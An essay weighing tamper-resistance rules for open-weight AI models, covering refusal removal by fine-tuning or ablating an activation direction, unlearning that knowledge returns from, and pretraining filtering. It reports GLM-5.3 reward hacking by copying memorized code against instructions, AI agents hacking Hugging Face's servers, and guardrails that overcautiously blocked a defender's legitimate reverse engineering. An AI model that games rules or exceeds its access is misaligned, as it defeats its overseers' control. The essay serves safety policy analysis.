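# Tamper-resistance requirements for open-weight AI models: one hazardous domain or every safeguard

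## Open weights, tampering and the two kinds of requirement

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI have all published models this way. Most such releases leave out the training data and code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Open-weight models appeal to users because they offer more control. A team can adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected, or run it on its own machines so that sensitive records stay in-house. The same control lets anyone retrain the model to answer questions that the developer trained it to refuse.

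Nobody has settled what developers should have to show before they publish an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, lists as an open question whether some open-weight models should face special requirements or get special exemptions. If a model is dangerous in one field, such as biology, a release rule could require only that the dangerous biological knowledge be durably absent from the weights. Or, because of that danger, it could require that every safeguard in the model survive retraining. The choice between these rules depends on what retraining does to a safeguard and on what "every safeguard" means.

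### Why safeguards around the model do not bind its user

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter all requests and answers, check who its customers are and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts.

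Developers cannot enforce these safeguards on someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the model, so a user can simply not start it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. Monitoring fails because no traffic reaches the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, says filters still offer some protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. That protection is useful, but a rule about severe harm cannot rely on it.

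The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the updated one sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and cannot be rolled back. Closing the download page slows the spread, but every existing copy keeps working. Any control the developer has therefore comes before publication. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights last.

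### What tampering is

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the example text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The procedure is the same whether a law firm tunes a model on its contracts or someone tunes it on answers to forbidden questions. Researchers call the first benign fine-tuning and the second adversarial fine-tuning. Tampering is a broader term for any change to the weights, or to the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs), that weakens a safeguard, intentionally or not.

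Tampering is common and cheap. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", jargon for a model altered to stop refusing requests. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes stripping the safeguards from several open-weight models as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards by accident. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to make the model forget.

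Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, measured by how much data, computation and skill someone who has the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

### Suppression and removal

That price depends a great deal on whether the safeguard hides knowledge or keeps it out.

Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests, but the facts behind the refused answers stay in the weights. Unlearning methods try to make a finished model forget a subject, but they too mostly hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description by Jain and colleagues of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

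Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model work out the year of another, so a model that had lost the 157 facts should have kept guessing. Instead, the model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on them. The retraining didn't include those facts, so they must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

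Their definition of removal is strict. If the fact that the World Health Organization started in 1948 were truly removed, the weights would be the same as if it had started in 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, which is an awkward limit in science, where many facts can be inferred from others.

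A model can also behave well in tests and still relearn a suppressed capability quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A randomly initialised network that had been trained to copy the oracle in the same way learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three models' outputs had matched before fine-tuning, so the difference in speed came from their weights.

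The simplest way to achieve removal is to keep the model from learning the hazardous knowledge in the first place. In pretraining-data filtering, the developer searches the training text for documents on the hazardous subject and drops them before the model is first trained. When knowledge is only suppressed, an attacker needs just a few examples to change the model's tendency to use what it already knows, and the rest of the subject comes back with them. With a filtered model, the attacker must supply data covering everything the model is to know, in sufficient quantity and quality for the model to learn it. This is possible but takes more effort; O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering outlasted safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between suppression and removal, at which a method weakens the knowledge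 inside the model without erasing it.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A threshold is a stated level of ability in a hazard domain, a field such as biology or cyber offence in which a model could enable severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades each domain separately, and its Critical level is above its High level. On 30 October 2026 the company launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a closed model for biology and drug development. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and as Critical in cyber, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

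The model scored 85.0% on one test of hazardous biology knowledge, above the indicative mark of 80% for High. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in that score, because the model may know the answers it refuses to give. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, but OpenAI lets it answer more. Without the correction for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%, which supports counting refusals as correct.

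There is even more reason to test what a model can do without its refusals when its weights are open. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, and to set lower thresholds than for closed models. Open models are not far behind closed ones in the relevant skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

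*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, calls a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment, for example if substitutes for one of them are already easy to get. A threshold is also incomplete because it sets when extra safeguards are required but not how much of the model they must cover.

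### The two requirements in symbols

M is the model the developer wants to publish, and M0 is the same model without safeguards. B is the attack budget, meaning the data, computation and effort available to the attacks that a safeguard must withstand. A(B) is the set of attacks that fit within B, and a(M) is what M becomes after attack a. C(d, M) is the measured capability of M in domain d, and T(d) is the threshold in that domain. A domain is triggered if M0's capability there reaches T(d), including whatever an attack within B could add. Both rules apply once at least one domain is triggered.

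The domain-specific requirement concerns the triggered domains and nothing else:

> For every triggered domain d and every attack a in A(B): C(d, a(M)) < T(d).

The whole-model requirement starts from a list S of safeguards. Each safeguard s has a score H(s, M), for instance the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and a minimum L(s) that the score must reach:

> For every safeguard s in S and every attack a in A(B): H(s, a(M)) ≥ L(s).

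Either rule can come with an adaptability condition, which protects ordinary users. Here f is benign fine-tuning for a legitimate task t, P is performance on that task, and ε is a small margin:

> For every legitimate task t: P(t, f(M)) ≥ P(t, f(M0)) − ε.

These lines do not require removal, because a refusal that survived every attack in A(B) would also satisfy them. Removal is debated because suppression rarely meets that standard.

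A tamper-resistance requirement means little unless it specifies B, the attacker's budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) separates strong resistance, where no amount of training pushes harm over the limit, from weak resistance, where exceeding the limit takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Only weak resistance looks realistic, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) put a sensible ceiling on the budget, because an attacker who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead. There is no agreed figure below that ceiling. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs nine tampering attacks on 21 models, responds to studies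 that differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics, so that one developer's "tamper-resistant" may not mean the same as another's.

Adaptability has to be a separate condition because resistance is easy to achieve when it is the only requirement. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would be useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* says the ability to learn harmless tasks is not strictly required, but warns that without it people with innocent aims would push to undo the defences.

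### Three things "whole-model" can mean

The whole-model requirement is only as definite as the list S, and people who ask for it may have quite different lists in mind.

They may mean durable removal in every hazard domain. S then contains a capability limit for each domain, such as biology, chemistry and cyber offence, whether or not the model comes near that domain's threshold. Each limit has to be well below the threshold, because a limit at the threshold would add nothing in a domain where the model cannot reach it anyway. On this reading, the whole-model requirement is a stricter version of the domain-specific one, applied in every domain, and the same tools work for both.

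They may instead mean durable conduct, where the model keeps refusing harmful requests of all kinds and behaving decently whatever an attacker within the budget does to it. These are tendencies more than stores of facts. A model doesn't need rare documents to produce an insult, so there is no obvious set of texts a developer could leave out of training to prevent one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for propensities like these, which leaves methods that act on the finished model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents one such method, meant to slow harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving harmless fine-tuning.

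Or they may mean locked weights, which resist all fine-tuning, including the useful kind. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic schemes in which nobody can modify the weights without authorization. As long as such a lock holds, it protects any list S against retraining, but it fails the adaptability condition outright. It is also questionable to call such a model "open". Casper and colleagues do not count encrypted or hardware-locked models as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, since users cannot run the full model independently.

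### One model, two rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a general-purpose language model, Model X, and wants to publish the weights. Without safeguards, it scores 85 on a biology test whose threshold is 80, and 50 on a cyber test with the same threshold. Suppose also that no attack within the budget lifts the cyber score above 60. If a week of fine-tuning on exploit code raised that score to 82, cyber would be a triggered domain too.

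The domain-specific requirement is that the published model's biology score stays below 80 after every attack within B. To meet it, the developer will probably have to filter biology out of the training data and retrain, because patches to a finished model seldom withstand attack. The cyber knowledge and the ordinary refusals stay in the model, and the requirement allows its release even though somebody will remove the refusals soon afterward. The model in circulation will then write a phishing email or a racist tirade on request and score at most 60 in cyber, but its biology score will still be below 80.

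If "whole-model" means removal in every hazard domain, the developer must also remove offensive cyber and chemistry knowledge, even though Model X is not near the cyber threshold and may not be near the chemical one. If it means durable conduct, the developer must show that no attack within B can make Model X produce the phishing email or the tirade, and filtering out the biology does not help with that. If it means locked weights, Model X could comply with its biology knowledge intact behind its refusals, but the law firm that wanted to tune it on contracts would need a different model.

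## The case for protecting only the hazardous domain

Tests showed that Model X crossed one threshold, in biology, and that is the only reason its developer owes extra safeguards. The argument for a domain-specific requirement is that the developer should therefore have to deal with that danger and should then be free to publish the model. Nobody seems to have proposed such a rule in full, with a trigger, a duty to keep the capability out and an attack budget. The position described here combines views that different people hold, and some of them might reject the combination.

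### Matching the remedy to the danger

Suppose another company trains Model Y on text that happened to contain little hazardous biology. Model Y scores 60 in biology and 50 in cyber, crosses no threshold, and can be released under either rule. The developer of Model X then filters its training text, retrains, and gets a model with the same two scores. An attacker who strips the refusals from both models gets much the same tool from each. The domain-specific requirement lets both companies publish, but the whole-model requirement, if that means durable conduct, makes only the developer of Model X ensure that refusals to write phishing emails and racist tirades survive tampering, because of a danger its model no longer poses.

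A supporter of the whole-model requirement could respond that Model Y needs durable safeguards too. But that would make the threshold irrelevant and extend the requirement to almost every open release. A better answer is that Model X's original biology score indicated general ability, and therefore dangers that nobody had tested for. If that is right, the dispute is partly about how good the tests are.

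De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, comes closest to stating the principle. He proposes controlling "specific high-risk capabilities rather than entire models" because open distribution defeats many standard security measures and he doesn't want to stifle open development. A regulator could use this proposal to decide what to target, but it doesn't specify how long a developer must keep a removed capability from being restored, or against whom.

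The extra safeguards would also prevent little of the misuse that altered models already allow. Someone who wants a racist tirade can already pick from thousands of models that other people have altered to stop refusing. If Model X's refusals were permanent, that person would use one of those instead. This reasoning fails where Model X is much better at causing some harm than any model already available, but if that harm is severe, regulators ought to give it its own threshold.

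### Absence in place of refusal

The rule makes sense only if losing the refusals matters little once the knowledge is gone. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, thinks that even a model whose refusals no longer work at all is unlikely to be much help if it is deeply ignorant of the dangerous material.

The AI company Thinking Machines used related reasoning when it published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open release, because anyone can remove them. So it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them for offensive cyber skill and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The compliant versions gave no new help on those tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Outside testers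 had also probed Inkling for general misuse, treatment of vulnerable users and scheming, but the company describes testing the compliant versions only in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can serve good or bad ends.

This real-world decision resembles the domain-specific rule but supports only part of it. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models that people could already download, so "no new help" doesn't mean that Inkling lacks the capability. If every developer made the same comparison, each release would also raise the level against which the next one is judged. Inkling is not a frontier model, either. The company had no capability above the existing open level to remove, whereas the rule is about models that have one.

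For stronger models, Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities appear only if a model trains on the relevant material. Much of hazardous biology consists of specific findings (protocols, reagents, conditions, results) that a model learns from particular documents and would struggle to reason out. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could withhold those documents without affecting ordinary use. The company calls this an open research question. A capable model may re-derive what the developer filtered out, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge.

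Others share the aim but do not explicitly endorse the method. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI holds that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI had just tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Papadatos's remark could support requiring developers to remove the dangerous capabilities and publish the rest, but it could equally support keeping the whole model closed.

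Judd Rosenblatt, who heads the company AE Studio, is more specific. According to AE Studio's summary of his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, he wrote that the strongest open models should be American ones with dangerous capabilities removed before release. His position matches the removal half of the rule, and his company develops a technique for removing such capabilities.

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposing such a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment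 risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He thinks testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. He mentions research on modular training as a possible remedy. It aims to confine hazardous knowledge to parts of a network that a developer can leave out.

Amodei therefore supplies a threshold and a reason to publish models that fall below it. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that exceeds it, or whether removing the model's knowledge of biology would be enough to allow its release. His list of risks also doesn't fully fit the domain-specific rule, because it includes alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Filtering seems ill-suited to such tendencies.

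### What people lose when they cannot retrain

The other argument for protecting only the hazardous domain is that broader protection tends to make a model harder to modify. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call modifiability the core advantage of open models.

The broadest statement of the advantage is an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Fortune*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, in *Open letters about AI development*). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

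The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. They can use small specialised models for most tasks and pay frontier prices only for the hard ones. A firm that holds the weights also keeps what it has built if a supplier changes its terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says that an open model is a dependable base because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes further, describing open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

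Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or tools to people who run open models, so their enthusiasm is not surprising. Thinking Machines gives specific cases that are better evidence that retraining matters for safety work. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open gpt-oss models into classifiers that check content against a written safety policy. Access to model weights also let researchers discover how shallow refusal training is. For example, they found that they could switch refusals off by removing a single direction in a model's activations.

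Each group's losses depend on which whole-model rule regulators adopt. If the weights are locked, all of this work stops unless the developer authorises it. If the rule requires durable conduct, a firm could still tune a model on its contracts, but a researcher testing how dangerous the model is at worst could not make the version that never refuses within the attack budget. If developers must remove knowledge in every hazard domain, a chemistry department loses material even when the model was never dangerous in chemistry. A domain-specific rule affects only those users who work on the subject that triggered it.

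That exception is awkward in cyber. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models, including, according to The Next Web, GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. The incident shows how inflexible refusals can hinder a defender, although neither outlet reports that Hugging Face retrained any model. If a model like GLM-5.2 crossed the cyber threshold, the domain-specific rule would require its developer to remove the skills that Hugging Face needed.

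The industry letter offers mixed support for this case. Its signatories want defenders to have models "with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, which in cyber is an argument against removing hazardous capabilities. They concede that developers lose control of a model on release, but they don't discuss removing those capabilities first. However, they also ask for protections tied to real and demonstrated harms, which is close to the proportionality argument. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also notes that the letter doesn't call for every model to be open, which leaves room for a threshold.

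Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and customer control but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well. Papadatos makes the same complaint about cyber, where a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If Amodei is right about biology, the domain-specific rule looks best there, because defenders lose little when an open model lacks hazardous biological knowledge, whereas they may lose a lot when it lacks hazardous cyber knowledge.

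### Deaths from misuse against gains in safety research

A harder case is a model that would help amateurs make biological weapons. Some people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control think that releasing even this model could do more good than harm.

One rough estimate from 2025 uses COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, as its baseline. If open models at this level raised the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. The estimate uses a somewhat larger increase and comes to about 100,000 deaths a year, but this figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is probably more than the ordinary economic benefits.

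The benefits of open release are more safety research outside the AI companies and greater public awareness of what AI can do. If AI catastrophes would kill 20% of humanity in expectation, as assumed in the same estimate, the expected toll is about 1.6 billion people. Accepting 100,000 deaths in a year would then be worthwhile if the release lowered that toll by more than one part in 16,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure an effect of that size, and open release might increase the risk by helping outsiders build more capable systems. Someone who accepts the figures can still decline to campaign for such releases, because the estimated death toll is high and the benefit is speculative.

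A domain-specific rule would make much of this trade unnecessary. The research gains come from unrestricted fine-tuning, versions that never refuse, and access to a model's internals, and hardly any of this research needs virology. If a developer can filter out the virology and the gap in the model's knowledge lasts, the rule would prevent most of the expected deaths and let researchers keep nearly everything they use. Requiring durable conduct would take away the versions that never refuse, and requiring locked weights would take away unrestricted fine-tuning as well.

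Releasing the largest models may help safety research less than claimed. In 2025, outside safety researchers seem to have worked mostly with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open ones, and they may still do so. If the largest models were withheld, companies could reduce the loss to research by giving outside researchers better access to closed models. The risks of release also outweigh the benefits once a model can greatly speed up AI research, or can copy itself and keep running without human help. Those abilities depend on general skill in programming and planning, so filtering would do little to prevent them.

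### What has to be true for the case to hold

The case for a domain-specific rule depends on three factual claims, and the rule could fail if any of them is false. First, the capability must stay below the threshold after every attack within the budget. The results of O'Brien and colleagues on filtering are encouraging, but if a little fine-tuning can restore the capability, removing it differs from refusal training only in taking longer to undo. Second, the developer must be able to remove the domain without losing much useful knowledge. This looks harder for cyber, because exploits are built from ordinary programming. Third, the model must be unable to make up for the missing knowledge by reasoning or by reading documents that the user supplies.

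The tests have to find every severe danger, including those that an attacker could add by fine-tuning. The domain-specific rule depends more on testing than the whole-model rule does, because it gives no protection in a field that testers wrongly cleared. If Model X's cyber score was 50 only because the testers were bad at drawing out its skills, the developer will have removed the dangerous biology knowledge but released a model with dangerous hacking skills.

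Protecting only the hazardous domain is justified only if the harm from losing the other refusals is tolerable. Astral Codex Ten's list of what criminals might do with open weights includes harassment and child pornography alongside hacking and terrorism, and a model without hazardous biology knowledge can still help with crimes that don't require it. How much harm such a model adds to what existing models already allow is a factual question, but two people who agree on the answer could still choose different rules because they disagree about how much harm a society should tolerate.

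Finally, the case depends on people needing the weights themselves. Thinking Machines believes that hosted fine-tuning, where customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers, provides most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in this claim. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models but grants that closed access measurably lowers risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't work for a hospital that can't let records leave the building, or for a researcher who wants to examine the network's internals. If there are few such users, restricting the weights does less harm than the case assumes.

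## The case for protecting every safeguard

A domain-specific rule relies on tests to find where a model is dangerous and requires tamper-resistant safeguards only there. People who distrust the tests, or who worry about harms that no threshold covers, have reason to want more of the model's safeguards protected.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argue for part of this view. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), they say developers should open a model's weights "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they describe the first line of defence as making models harder to misuse even when anyone can download the weights. But one remedy they discuss, unlearning selected risky knowledge, would suit a domain-specific rule just as well. This section assembles the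 position from partial statements like these, and the people who made them might not accept all of it.

Protecting every safeguard demands more than protecting every hazardous domain, because safeguards also cover conduct, such as refusing to help with ordinary crimes and respecting the limits a user sets. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers and the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terror attack by cyber, biological or chemical means as a credible concern. This is a reason to make safeguards permanent in those three fields, but not a reason to do the same for a model's refusal to write racist tirades.

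### Capabilities that rise together

A model that crosses the biology threshold is usually good at science, programming and reasoning in general, so it or its successor may soon cross the cyber threshold too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also reports that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023.

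Open models repeat this progress some months later. Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that first reached an open model's score. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average gap of 8 points in 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber, and warns against drawing inferences about other fields. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured both general and cyber ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Newer figures come from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

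| Source | Date | Open models and field | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
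| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model, general ability | 177 days |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tests differ. AISI's own series does show the gap in cyber narrowing from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. The true gap may be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of closed models. Even a nine-month lag gives a regulator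 little time between one field becoming dangerous in open models and the next.

The best reply is that published weights don't improve by themselves. Higher scores come from the next model, which gets its own tests. If Model X's successor crosses the cyber threshold, its developer has to remove that capability as well. The lag figures are therefore a good reason to test every hazard domain at every release. They also suggest that models dangerous in only one field may be common only briefly. Once a model crosses the thresholds for biology, chemistry and cyber, the domain-specific rule covers all three and differs little from a requirement to protect every hazard domain, though the dispute about conduct remains.

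A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its ability in any one field. Özcan and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch AI's index, and the open model Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scores 152. The higher score doesn't establish that Kimi K2.6 poses the same risk, because the index doesn't test weapons knowledge. Developers can also choose, to some extent, which skills to improve. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 called its cyber capabilities "emergent", implying that they came with better coding, whereas Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies as fine-tuning their open models to be better at cyber tasks.

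### Dangers that tests miss

GLM-5.3 raises another problem for the domain-specific rule, because testing its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at release revealed little about what further training could make of it. The two share a base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as writing that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text. In July, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, while Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview earned 57%. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result. GLM-5.3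 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

Ordinary tests also understate what models can do. AISI thinks its cyber results are slightly low for open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a particular prompt that Z.ai had supplied. If a prompt can matter that much in mathematics, a determined attacker may well find one that makes a model better at hacking.

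If a hidden capability comes to light after an open model is released, nobody can recall the model. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Özcan and colleagues fear that people will notice a dangerous threshold only after a model that crossed it has been released and misused.

Durable refusals would help protect against such testing errors. A refusal to help with hacking works the same way whether the model's hacking score of 50 is correct or should have been 85. Suppose that testers have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing Model X in cyber and the same chance in chemistry, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is then 19%, and the domain-specific rule offers no protection when one occurs. Durable removal in every hazard domain would also help, but only in the domains listed.

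Tests of tamper resistance can be wrong in the same way as capability tests. An evaluator can certify that a safeguard withstood every known attack within the test budget. If someone finds an attack a year later that needs fewer resources, it will work on every copy of the model. The whole-model rule would thus rely on safeguards instead of capability tests, and safeguards added to finished models have a poor record against tampering.

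A developer can instead make the capability tests harsher. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before deciding to publish it. A regulator could also add a margin. If better prompting and fine-tuning might add 15 points to a cyber score, a model that scores 65 in a routine test should count as having reached a threshold of 80. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is partly due to budget, since Z.ai is a large developer and few attackers could repeat its post-training, though a state might.

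Özcan and colleagues also suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models. That could expose hidden capabilities before a wider release, provided none of the researchers leaks the weights.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, so it was not purely discovering flaws.

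Even so, the most serious problem with a domain-specific rule is the dangerous capabilities it misses, because harsher tests and wider margins help only with dangers somebody thought to measure.

### Dangers of behaviour

Filtering a field out of a model's training data is unlikely to prevent dangerous dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users or act beyond instructions. Amodei's call for alignment testing reflects this concern.

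Irregular found a mild example of misbehaviour in GLM-5.3. The company told the model not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by bypassing a rule central to the task. Copying code in a test is harmless, but the same model can carry an attack through several stages of a simulated network, and Irregular argues that misbehaviour calls for more caution in a model with such skills.

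Fine-tuning can also remove good behaviour by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and warn that standard evaluations often miss the change. If a law firm tunes Model X on contracts, the resulting assistant might ignore an instruction not to send a draft to the other side. The domain-specific rule would not cover this failure.

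However, tamper resistance preserves whatever behaviour a model already has, so developers need to instil good behaviour before protecting it is useful. Irregular found cheating in Z.ai's official, unmodified release of GLM-5.3. A rule that made that model's behaviour permanent would have stopped users from training the cheating away.

The attacker is also different. Someone who wants help with a bioweapon will work to remove a model's refusals, but few people want an assistant that disobeys them. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would follow malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Users benefit from that resistance and have no reason to remove it. A rule could require only that such safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning, which is a far smaller attack budget than a rule about weapons would have to cover. Irregular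 advises organisations to test how well a model follows restrictions before they give it more autonomy.

This reply doesn't cover people who want a model to deceive others, or an agent that serves its operator well while harming outsiders. Only safeguards on a model's conduct that survive tampering would help against these people, if anyone can build them.

### Serious crimes below every threshold

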